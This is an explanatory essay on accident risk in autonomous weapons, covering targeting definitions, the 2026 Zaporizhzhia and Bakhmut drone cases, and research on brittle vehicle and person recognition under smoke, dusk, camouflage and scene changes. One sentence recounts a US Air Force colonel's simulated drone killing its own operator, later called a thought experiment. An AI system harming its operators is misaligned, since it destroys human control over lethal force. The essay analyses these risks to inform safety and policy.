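# Accident risks of autonomous weapons: brittleness, error correction and machines that cannot recognise their own faults

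## Autonomous weapons and what counts as an accident

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person decides to switch it on and where to send it, and its sensors and software then determine which vehicle, building or soldier it strikes. Armed forces have had narrow forms of such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles or to home in on enemy radars. The war in Ukraine has added cheap drones with small onboard computers.

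Much of the public argument about autonomous weapons is over whether a machine may legally or morally kill, and who is responsible when it does. A smaller literature treats these weapons as a safety problem. Any weapon can hit the wrong target, but the worry is that an autonomous one may do so in conditions its makers never foresaw, with no soldier in a position to notice and stop it, and with nothing in its own signals to show that anything is wrong. Assessing that risk requires defining a wrong strike, which is difficult.

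### Who picks the target

Most writers start from the definitions in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. A weapon is autonomous if it selects its own targets and semi-autonomous if an operator selects them, even if software then tracks the target, times the shot and steers the missile. Selecting a target means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack. A specific group is something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not any tank of a given model. An officer who sends out a weapon to destroy whatever tanks it finds has therefore not selected a target in the policy's sense.

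The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition and notes that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Neither definition requires artificial intelligence. A missile that matches radar pulses against a stored list can be autonomous, but a drone that uses a neural network to chase a truck is not autonomous if its pilot picked the truck.

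In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes three degrees of control by what a person can still do once the machine is running. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. Ukraine's new interceptor drones work roughly this way: the defence ministry says an operator selects the incoming attack drone and gives the command, and the interceptor then chases it (Outlook India, 2026).

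In supervised operation, the machine acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, has an automatic mode that fires on whatever it classifies as a threat unless the crew intervenes. Scharre cautions that stopping a machine may take time, because the supervisor must first realise that something is wrong and then work out what to do, and signals may arrive late.

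Nobody can intervene while a weapon is operating fully autonomously. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives on the source. Scharre compares fully autonomous operation to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out whether it worked only after coming home.

American usage counts both supervised and fully autonomous weapons as "autonomous", so the term covers a Patriot battery with a crew at the screens and a Harpy that no one is supervising. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear. A fire-and-forget missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends on how people use the missile rather than on its design.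 If a crew fires the same missile from too far away into a strait with ferries in it, the missile may well end up selecting the target itself.

A definition that begins at launch also misses earlier failures. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that software may shape targeting advice and strike planning before launch. The American wording may also change. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that a presidential memo of June 2026 requires an updated directive.

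### One attack, step by step

Suppose a drone has a camera and an onboard computer running software trained on many example pictures to recognise tanks. Its operators have launched it towards an area and have no communication link to it.

The attack begins with sensing. The camera turns light into a grid of numbers many times a second. Dust, dusk and distance degrade those numbers, and later steps work only with what the camera recorded.

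Next, in the detection step, the software searches each image for regions that might contain an object of interest and marks them off from the background. It then classifies each marked region by comparing it with the patterns it has learned. In the ICRC's more general terms, it compares sensed features such as heat, shape, movement or speed with a target profile. The software outputs a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, such as "tank, 0.83". The score reflects how strongly the region resembles the examples of tanks used in training, and may differ from the probability that the object is a tank.

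The software then compares the score *s* with a threshold *t* that someone set before launch. If *s* is at least *t*, the software treats the object as a target. Otherwise, it keeps searching. Designers can add conditions, for instance that the object must lie inside a set boundary or score above *t* in several images in a row. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person looks at the image and makes the decision instead.

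In the final step, the strike, the guidance software keeps the object in view and steers towards it until the warhead goes off. This task is separate from recognising the object and can fail independently.

The software can make two kinds of error. It can score a tractor above the threshold, a false alarm that leads the weapon to attack it, or score a tank below the threshold, a missed target that the weapon flies past. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed targets, as some invented figures show. Suppose the drone examines 1,000 objects, of which ten are tanks. With a low threshold, the software accepts nine of the ten tanks and wrongly accepts 2 per cent of the other 990 objects, which is about 20. If the weapon, or a batch of identical ones, attacks everything the software accepts, roughly 20 attacks out of 29 hit something that is not a tank. With a higher threshold,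 the software might accept six tanks and only 0.2 per cent of the other objects, which is about two. A quarter of the attacks then still hit something that is not a tank, and four tanks escape.

The software in the first case correctly identified 98 per cent of the non-tanks, which would look respectable in a test report. Yet most of its attacks were on non-tanks, because they far outnumbered the tanks. So an error rate means little unless we know where the weapon will fly. The same software would do much less unintended harm over ground that held only enemy armour. This is partly why Scharre, who is worried about these weapons, still thought in 2016 that militaries could probably use them lawfully in a few settings without civilians, such as under the sea.

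### Failure, accident and unintended engagement

Department of Defense policy is meant to prevent unintended engagements, which it defines as the "use of force against persons or objects" that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term includes collateral damage, meaning harm to bystanders and their property, only when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

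"Failure" is much broader. The Pentagon's definition covers any loss of intended function and any inability to perform as intended, whether the cause is a malfunction, a coding error, a confused operator, jamming, a decoy or a situation nobody anticipated. An enemy who fools a weapon with a plywood tank has therefore caused a failure, even if the weapon hits only the decoy. Scharre defines a failure as a loss of effective control, in which the system no longer behaves as its operator intends. By this definition, software can run exactly as written and still fail if it does not do what the operator wanted.

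UNIDIR adopts the definition of failure in the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive, and defines an accident as a failure that leads to unintended harm to people. Since weapons are meant to hurt people, UNIDIR counts harm as unintended if it falls on people nobody meant to harm, or happens at a time or place nobody intended. A drone that loses its target and falls into an empty field is a failure, but it would be an accident if it hit a farmer. Limiting the definition to people seems too narrow. A school burnt down or a friendly radar destroyed by mistake is also unintended harm, and the Pentagon's phrase "persons or objects" covers both.

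Some harms look like accidents to the victims but are not. If a commander sends a weapon to kill civilians and it kills them, nothing has failed. This is deliberate misuse, and a more reliable weapon would make it worse. If a commander attacks an ammunition depot expecting the blast to kill two people next door, and it does, their deaths are foreseen harm, whether or not they are lawful.

If an autonomous drone's engine fails and the drone falls on a house, killing a family, this is an accident with an autonomous weapon by UNIDIR's definition. But it isn't evidence about the risks of autonomy, since a piloted drone would have fallen on the same house. To blame an accident on a weapon's autonomy, one has to identify something that a person in the loop would probably have done differently, which people discussing these cases often fail to do.

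Whether a wrong strike is an accident depends on intention, which comes in degrees. An officer who knows that the drone described earlier mostly hits tractors, and releases it over farmland, does not intend to hit any particular tractor but knows that some will be hit. The Pentagon's own glossary allows a mild form of this. Under its definition, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, not getting the risk as low as possible "by never engaging targets". That is a reasonable policy for a military, but it means that someone has accepted a certain number of wrong strikes before the first launch. The larger that number, the less sense it makes to call each one an accident.

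### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian forces sent about six small fixed-wing drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Most of what is publicly known about the attack comes from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, through summaries such as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* and Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

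Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators had examined wreckage from this attack and others with the same type of drone, the mass-produced Molniya. The drones had video cameras but no antennas for an operator to reach them, and none of the drones was transmitting. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which hobbyists and students can buy from $249. The computers were not encrypted, so the specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object the software had learned to attack. Nvidia looked at the reporters' photographs and confirmed that the modules were its own, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

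The missing antennas and the radio silence show, about as firmly as wreckage can, that nobody was flying the drone at the end. They do not show that software picked the target, because a drone without a radio can also fly to coordinates entered before launch, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The list of target types in the code is better evidence that software picked it, because a weapon that only flies to coordinates does not need such a list. But the list shows what the software could do, not what it did on that flight, and the press accounts cite no log of the final seconds. The drone's apparent course towards the propane tanks at the station is inferred from the list and the location.

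There are other reasons for caution. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wrecks of two drones, but Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreck of the one that killed the three civilians. The examiners were all Ukrainian, and Outlook India notes that their assessment has no public Russian confirmation. But Ukraine had found similar wreckage, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, before the July attack, and it says Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May. The reconstruction is probably right.

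Even if this is right, the Molniya may not have been an autonomous weapon. The press assumed it was, but the summaries differ on what the operators did. In the Hindustan Times version, they gave the drone an area but no target, and its software was to search there for a kind of object it had learned to recognise. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, they launched it at the petrol station and the software selected the "final aim point". On the second account, one could argue that a person chose the petrol station as the target and the software chose only which part of it to hit, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's rules.

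The better test is whether the software would have attacked somebody else's propane tank if the drone had drifted a few streets off course and found one. If so, the software selected the target, and the operators' choice of station determined only where the search began. Judging by what investigators say they found in the code, it would have attacked. But this is a judgement about a borderline case, and future cases will be borderline in the same way.

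The fault seems to lie in the last step, the strike. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach. Sensing, detection and classification may all have worked. Steering around walls requires a separate function from keeping a tank in the middle of the picture, and a cheap drone may lack it. The published evidence does not rule out other explanations, including wind, damage in flight, or software that misidentified something near the wall as a tank.

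Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, told the Times that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians. She may well be right, but that does not show that they died because the machine chose badly. Most likely, it chose the target its operators wanted and then flew into a building, which piloted drones also do. A pilot with a live picture might have pulled up, or might have seen people and broken off the attack, but jamming might also have cut the picture a few seconds before impact.

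Whether the deaths count as an accident depends on the question being asked. The collision was a failure, since the operators presumably did not want to hit a wall. The three people were not the target, so in the narrow sense the harm to them was unintended. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes this point in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

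Yet the operators planned to detonate propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, where anyone would expect people to be nearby. Nothing public shows whether they wanted civilian deaths or merely did not mind them. If they wanted them, this was misuse that missed its target, and if they did not mind them, it was foreseen harm that fell on different people from those expected. The word "accident" fits the drone's flight into the wall, but using it for the whole event seems a mistake because it shifts attention from the people who launched the drone to the drone itself.

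Tom's Hardware reports that Zaporizhzhia has since hung about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If the sheets work, the software will score the tanks below its detection threshold and the drone will fail to recognise them as targets. Its next action will then depend on its programming and on what else nearby looks like a propane tank.

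### The test near Bakhmut

An earlier attack came to light only in June 2026, when Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described it at a press event organised by Ukraine's embassy in London. New Scientist reported it, and the fullest retelling is *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, in the Ukrainian outlet Главком. Kokhanovskyy said that about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in the east, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front in around ten minutes. They then switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which they were to attack anything their recognition software detected within a set area. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards showed several dead soldiers and a wrecked truck.

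This is a clearer example of full autonomy than Zaporizhzhia because nobody had named a target, not even a petrol station, but the evidence is weaker. It comes from one man's account of an event two years earlier, and *Potrjeno* (2026), a report on the Slovenian news site Siol, adds that the drones were not his company's. There is no footage of the strikes. People concluded that the quadcopters had killed the soldiers because the bodies lay where the quadcopters had been and looked like the victims of other drone attacks. That is plausible on a battlefield full of drones, but the presence of so many also makes it more likely that a different drone killed them.

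The story shows no sign of an accident, but the test's set-up could not have revealed one. A survey afterwards can count bodies, but it cannot show whether a man had his hands up or what the rest of the ten drones hit. The Ukrainian news agency УНІАН, in *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, repeats the technology site Ars Technica's concerns that it is unclear how well these drones picked targets compared with human pilots, and that sending them to attack whatever they find risks hitting civilians or one's own side. Kokhanovskyy said the test led to no wider use because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but he added that officials were talking with companies about loosening the rule.

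People still cite two older stories as precedents. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya in 2020, but nobody has confirmed it. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a London conference about a simulated drone that killed its own operator, but he later described the story as a thought experiment.

### How common such weapons are in late 2026

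News reports on "AI drones" run together two kinds of software, one of which is everywhere and the other still rare.

In the common kind, software steers the drone for the last seconds of its flight. A pilot finds and marks a target, and the software keeps tracking it when jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and the Hindustan Times reports that both armies now use it routinely. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. In the ministry's trials that month, a drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm that sells a bolt-on module from $150, claims the module raises hit rates two to five times. All of this is semi-autonomous, because a person picks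 the target. The software can still fail, for example by switching from the marked truck to the one beside it, but a person has already looked at the scene.

Software that picks its own targets appears, from public reports, to be in trials. Russia began testing it on the Molniya drone in May, after months of tests on another drone, the V2U. Ukraine has tried its own system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the Times. As of August, Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those attacks. Both countries run their trials on enemy targets, so there is little difference between testing the software and using it.

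Outside this war, the United States maintains that its military AI does not select or strike targets on its own. But NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. In it, the Pentagon anticipates that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". Governments meeting in Geneva in November were still to decide whether to negotiate rules.

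Jamming pushes both armies towards the second kind of software, because a drone that needs no radio link has no link to jam and does not reveal where its operator is. The change is also small. As the Hindustan Times explains, a drone that follows a pilot's choice and a drone that makes its own can share the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final decision. An observer on the ground cannot tell them apart. Investigators could say as much as they did about Zaporizhzhia because whoever built that drone had not encrypted it, so any count of autonomous attacks so far includes only those that left readable wreckage or that somebody chose to talk about.

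## Brittleness: why performance collapses in unfamiliar conditions

Brittleness is a sharp drop in performance when conditions differ from those a system was built or trained for. Software that mistakes 2 per cent of non-tanks for tanks over one stretch of farmland may mistake 20 per cent over the next, because the light is lower or the fields hold a type of harvester missing from its training pictures. The error rate in a test report is only an average over the conditions of that test.

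The term "brittleness" comes from materials, where a glass bar snaps under too much load while a copper one bends. David Woods, an engineer who studies how complex systems fail, has applied it to autonomous machines since 1987. In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, he describes brittleness as "a sudden collapse in performance when events challenge system boundaries". Woods (2018) explains in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that the boundary is a zone in which a system passes from one kind of performance to another. It may be sharp or blurred, it may move, and people may misunderstand where it lies. He calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, a system's ability to stretch when something surprises it. A hospital shows some of this ability when it calls in off-duty staff after a train crash.

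A brittle system can be accurate in the conditions it was made for, perhaps right 99 per cent of the time, and still fail in unfamiliar ones. It can also be reliable, in the sense that it behaves the same way under the same conditions, unlike a missile with a loose connector. For example, brittle software may mistake a harvester for a tank every time it is given the same picture.

Scharre objects to calling complex autonomous systems unpredictable across the board, because they may behave predictably and safely in most conditions. They are unpredictable in the sense that operators lack confidence about how they will behave in the others. Brittleness is most dangerous when nobody knows which conditions will make a system fail. If a crew knows that its drone can't recognise anything in fog, it can keep the drone on the ground when fog comes in.

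### Why the average error rate misleads

Inaccuracy can be dangerous without any brittleness, as with the drone that mostly hit tractors. The rarer the targets, the worse the problem becomes. If one object in 1,000 is a real target, and the software detects 99 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of everything else, the share of alarms that are right is

(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09.

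So about 9 per cent of alarms are right.

Real ratios of threats to non-threats can be worse. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to stop and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. If software with the error rates above checked each of these once, it would raise about 410 false alarms and nine correct ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be right. Many of those aircraft never flew near a Patriot battery, so this calculation gives only a sense of scale.

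In those examples the errors are spread evenly. Now suppose that a weapon errs on 1 per cent of cases in familiar conditions, which make up 95 per cent of what it meets, and on 40 per cent of cases in the other 5 per cent. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0295,

or 2.95 per cent. Of that, 2 percentage points come from the unfamiliar conditions, so two thirds of all errors fall in a twentieth of the cases.

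A weapon that errs 2.95 per cent of the time in all conditions has the same average error rate as the brittle weapon, so a buyer who saw only the average could not tell them apart. But the brittle weapon's errors come in clusters. A smoky afternoon or an unfamiliar model of lorry can produce a series of wrong labels. Requiring several consecutive images to agree doesn't help much if they all contain the same smoke.

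The 5 per cent error rate also depends on where the weapon is used. If the army moves it to a front where half of the objects it encounters are unfamiliar, the error rate rises to 20.5 per cent, even with the same code. A test held only in familiar conditions would have shown an error rate of 1 per cent.

### The jets at the date line

In conventional software, programmers write the rules, and performance can collapse where a rule is missing or wrong. The usual example is the F-22, then the US Air Force's newest fighter. In February 2007 a group of F-22s left Hawaii for Okinawa on the type's first overseas deployment. About a third of the way through the 12-hour flight, Time reported, their satellite navigation and communications began to malfunction. One pilot contacted the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, but the jets still had to follow their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. According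 to Time, the F-22's 1.7 million lines of code contained no instructions for crossing the International Date Line. Lockheed Martin had a patch within 48 hours.

The story has become more dramatic in the retelling. Scharre writes that eight jets suffered a total computer failure. FlightGlobal counted 12 aircraft, and The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007) counted six. The Air Force's account, Johnson's *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007), mentions only a software issue affecting the navigation system, and when FlightGlobal asked about the date line, the Air Force would not discuss specifics. A partial failure seems more likely than a total one, since one pilot could still call the manufacturer. Crossing the date line probably caused the failure, since the line lies about a third of the way from Hawaii to Okinawa.

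The press accounts do not include the faulty code, but a simple example shows how such a mistake can happen. Near the date line, longitude jumps from 180° west to 180° east. If a program calculates an aircraft's movement by subtracting its old longitude from its new one, the result at the crossing will be that the aircraft has gone almost all the way around the world. Any function that relies on this result will then start from a wrong value. The program would fail on every Pacific crossing even though it worked on every flight over the continental United States.

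Scharre argues that the date line was a foreseeable condition, yet testing did not reveal how the software would react to it.

### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

Recognition software that learns from examples has no list of rules that someone could check for gaps. During training, an algorithm adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the software's outputs match the labels people gave the training pictures. Any pattern that correlates with a label helps produce a match, even if it has nothing to do with the object. If every tank in the training pictures stands on grass and every lorry on tarmac, the software can learn to treat grass as a sign of a tank, which may fail when it is used somewhere else.

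Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. It stops working under distribution shift, when the data a system receives in use differs from its training data. Even a subtle difference can cause a malfunction, according to *AI Accidents*, a Georgetown University policy brief (Arnold and Toner, 2021).

In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, an early warning that networks may rely on something quite different from what people see. As Scharre recounts, the networks they studied were generally about as good as people at identifying objects. But when shown images that looked to a person like static or wavy lines, the networks labelled them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Those networks are long obsolete, and the researchers had generated the images to fool them, so the study is poor evidence of how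 often a network would make such mistakes with images from a camera over a battlefield. But it showed that people can't foresee a network's mistakes just by asking which objects look alike.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured the shortcut problem in synthetic aperture radar images, which are built from radar echoes and can be made at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, the standard test of vehicle recognition in these images has been MSTAR, a public set of images of ten kinds of military vehicle, on which modern networks score about 99 per cent. Shaya blanked out the centre of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge, then trained and tested a network on what was left. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The training and test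 images share so much background that a network can identify the vehicle from the ground alone. Other researchers had noticed this by 2004.

He then used ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger set of images that shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes. He trained the network on two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on a factory, a city and a woodland. It scored 96.8 per cent on images held back from the training scenes, but 22.8 per cent in the new scenes, where guessing would give about 2.5 per cent.

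When he blanked out everything except a square around the vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing some of the errors. But this recovered only 8 points of a 74-point loss. The square was wider than most of the vehicles and still showed some ground, which may account for part of the remaining loss. The vehicles' own radar image may also change with their surroundings.

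The radar's viewing angle mattered too. Shaya kept the number of training images fixed and varied the angles at which the radar had taken them. Networks scored about 83 to 89 per cent at the angle they were trained on. The average score fell to 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. The decline was steep but not sudden, which fits Woods's remark that a boundary can be blurred.

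These figures do not predict how a weapon would perform. The work is a preprint by one author, and the scene test was harsh because most of its training images came from a single scene. Confusing one kind of car with another also counted as an error, whereas a weapon may only need to tell tanks from everything else. The direction of the result is still well supported. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the newer images, reports that methods successful on earlier data could not handle changes of angle and scene. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review, finds the same weakness across the field.

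Not every shift causes a collapse. *YOLOatr* (2025) describes software for recognising military vehicles in thermal images, which record heat. The software was trained on vehicles one to two kilometres away and still scored about 85 per cent when tested at 2.5 to 3.5 kilometres. A more distant vehicle looks smaller and fainter but keeps much the same shape, which may be why this shift was less damaging than a change of scene.

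### Smoke, dust and darkness

Weather and light can cause the same trouble even when the scene does not change. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested software that finds people in drone pictures for search and rescue. They digitally altered two sets of pictures shot in clear daylight to imitate nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and dusk, each at three strengths. They then ran three detection programs of different designs on the altered pictures, keeping the minimum score for a detection fixed, as it would be on a real flight. The results below are for the lower-altitude pictures, with each condition at its strongest.

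| Condition | People found by Faster R-CNN | People found by RT-DETR | People found by YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 87.9% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Rain | 77.8% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Smoke | 30.3% | 31.9% | 39.1% |
| Dust | 16.0% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Dim dusk | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rain hardly affects performance here, but all three programs fail at dusk. Smoke and dust reduce contrast by almost the same amount, yet dust harms performance much more, and the researchers could not determine which property of dust was responsible. Anyone predicting the effect of dust from the smoke result alone would have underestimated it.

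The two authors, both at an American high school, acknowledge that their degraded pictures are simulations. When they ran YOLOv11 on 300 real night pictures taken by drones, it found 2 of 759 people, but those pictures also showed different scenes from its training data, so darkness may not be the only cause. Retraining with mildly darkened pictures helped the programs find between 6 and 19 per cent of people at the darkest simulated level. On the real night pictures, the retrained YOLOv11 found 4 people instead of 2.

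Thermal cameras work in the dark, but they have limits too. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained seven versions of a common detector on different combinations of thermal footage to recognise drones, a task that interceptor drones and air defences must also perform. Even the best version missed more than 40 per cent of the drones. It did worst with very small drones, cluttered urban backgrounds, and thermal crossover, when an object is about as warm as what lies behind it. Military vehicles are also difficult to recognise. According to *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), a thermal image depends on engine heat, how well each material holds warmth, and earlier weather. A tank that has just been driven may look quite different from one that has stood in the rain all night.

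Most of the errors in these two studies are missed detections, and for many weapons a miss is the safer error. A drone that hunts tanks and cannot recognise any will probably attack nothing. But if the software is also supposed to notice bystanders and hold fire, a program that detects nobody at dusk would clear every strike at dusk. The danger of a missed detection therefore depends on what the weapon does when the detector reports nothing. In *AegisBench*, the strongest glare caused the opposite error, raising one program's false alarms from 33 to 655.

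### Why war makes it worse

A company that makes parcel-sorting software can photograph millions of parcels in the warehouse where the software will run. Armies rarely have comparable data. *AutoDetect* (2025) reports that large and varied public collections of military images are scarce, and its own, assembled from online material, has 1,456 pictures. Armies presumably hold more in secret, but they too have few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle in bad weather. Measured radar images cost far more to collect than ordinary photographs. Simulation is the usual substitute, but *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated radar images do not generalise well to real ones.

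Training data also goes out of date. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, give the example of an army that changes its uniforms, so that software trained on the old ones no longer recognises its soldiers reliably. They don't measure this effect, but it is hard to dispute. Crews weld cages onto tanks, units repaint captured vehicles, and shelling turns a street the software could recognise into rubble within months. A burnt-out tank may look enough like a working one to be attacked again, perhaps while rescuers are next to it.

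Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a UNIDIR study of data problems in military systems, argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build and test a weapon. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* retells one of his examples. In an October 2020 presentation, an executive at a military sensor company boasted that its algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, but the accompanying video showed it marking a tree and a person walking across a car park as identical targets. Software has improved since, but many civilian objects resemble military ones. Irregular forces use ordinary pickup trucks, and from above a farmer carrying a long tool may look like a man carrying a rifle. Training on more pictures cannot resolve such cases if the difference isn't visible in the image.

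In war, the enemy also tries to cause the shift. He looks for a detector's weak spot and can exploit it repeatedly once he has found it. In the earlier example, the environment determined that 5 per cent of cases were unfamiliar. An enemy who has learned what confuses the weapon can partly control that share.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to recognise 15 types of military vehicle, using only 24 pictures of each and none showing camouflage. The detectors did substantially worse on real photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multispectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Most of the test photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to see, so the difficulty was telling the types apart when their distinguishing details were covered.

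The team then used image-generating AI to add camouflage to the training pictures. On a 0-to-100 scale that counts both misses and false detections, this raised the score by 20.1 points for branches and 14.4 for netting. For multispectral covers, the score rose by 4.4 points, and only after the team fine-tuned the image generator on real examples. Designers can therefore recover some of the lost performance with little effort if they know which disguise to expect, but an enemy has good reason to choose a different one.

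Camouflage can make the software miss a real tank, whereas a decoy shows it the features of a target where there is none. Attacking a decoy usually just wastes a weapon, but it can kill people nearby. Arnold and Toner describe a hypothetical case in which insurgents cause a targeting system to mark school buses as enemy vehicles.

Camouflage can also harm bystanders indirectly. An army whose drones keep missing hidden tanks will be tempted to lower the score a target needs before the drones attack, and the drones will then also accept more tractors as targets.

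### Whether larger models solve the problem

Brittleness may be temporary, since fewer things should be unfamiliar to a model with more capacity and more varied training data. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It tested eight kinds of detector on new images of military vehicles, and the bigger models did better than the smaller ones. Extra training on other aerial pictures also helped. Scharre agrees that more sophisticated systems can handle a wider range of situations.

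All the models in the *Comparative Study* still struggled with small objects seen from the air, which is how a drone first sees most of its targets. Lenhard and colleagues found that the choice of training footage mattered more than the detector's size or generation. A larger model can make better use of its training images, but it cannot make up for missing ones, such as images of an enemy vehicle in fog.

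Shaya also tried a model that its makers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, expecting the additional radar data to help. It relied on the background more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs did, and it scored 16.8 per cent in the new scenes. The official results for the same dataset rank the two networks the other way round, at 19.5 per cent and 16.5 per cent, so the order means little, but both networks performed very poorly.

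Adding training data can even worsen performance on whatever is still left out. In another of Shaya's experiments, accuracy was 22.4 per cent when networks had to recognise vehicles at an angle 45 degrees from any in their training data. He then added training images at the new angle for most types of vehicle but not for a few. Accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 per cent, because the network assigned most of their images to types it had now been trained on at that angle. Similarly, if an army collected pictures of enemy armour from every angle but neglected farm machinery, its software could become more likely to label a combine harvester as armour.

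These studies mostly tested compact models, and the largest image models of 2026 have learned from far more material. They may well do better, though probably not on the cheap onboard computers that Russia and Ukraine put in their drones. Woods has heard versions of this argument since the 1980s. He writes that each time, people play down brittleness because they expect the next advance in AI or control theory to remove it, and then new collapses occur. The history he describes is a reason to doubt any particular promise, but it can't rule out that the boundary will move far enough for some uses.

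Scharre calls added capability a "double-edged sword" because the more complex a system is, the harder it is for even well-trained operators to predict what it will do in a given situation. Failures become rarer, but operators know less about when the remaining ones will happen, which makes them harder to avoid. An operator can understand a weapon that matches radar pulses against a stored list well enough to say what would fool it, but nobody can do that for a network trained on a million pictures.

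The objection is strongest when comparing simple rule-based weapons with learned ones, and weaker when comparing a small neural network with a large one, since both are opaque. Even then, a better score in good conditions may not show where a program will start to fail. On the high-altitude pictures in *AegisBench*, the program that found the most people in clear daylight, 79 per cent, found nobody at the mildest level of dusk. The program with the lowest daylight score, 75 per cent, still found 45 per cent at that level of dusk.

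Suppose that a larger model reduces the unfamiliar cases in the earlier example from 5 per cent to 1 per cent but still gets 40 per cent of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 1.39 per cent, less than half the older weapon's 2.95 per cent. Suppose also that crews know exactly when the older weapon fails and ground it then, while nobody can predict when the new one will fail. The older weapon then errs only 1 per cent of the time and is the safer of the two, although it stays on the ground for a twentieth of its missions. It loses that advantage if commanders under pressure launch it in unfamiliar conditions anyway.

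## Why a machine may not recognise its own faults

Brittleness would matter much less if a weapon could detect when it was outside the conditions it was built for. It could then hold fire in smoke, for example, or refer the decision to a person, and nobody would have to predict exactly where it would fail. This would require fault recognition, a system's ability to detect from its own signals that it is wrong.

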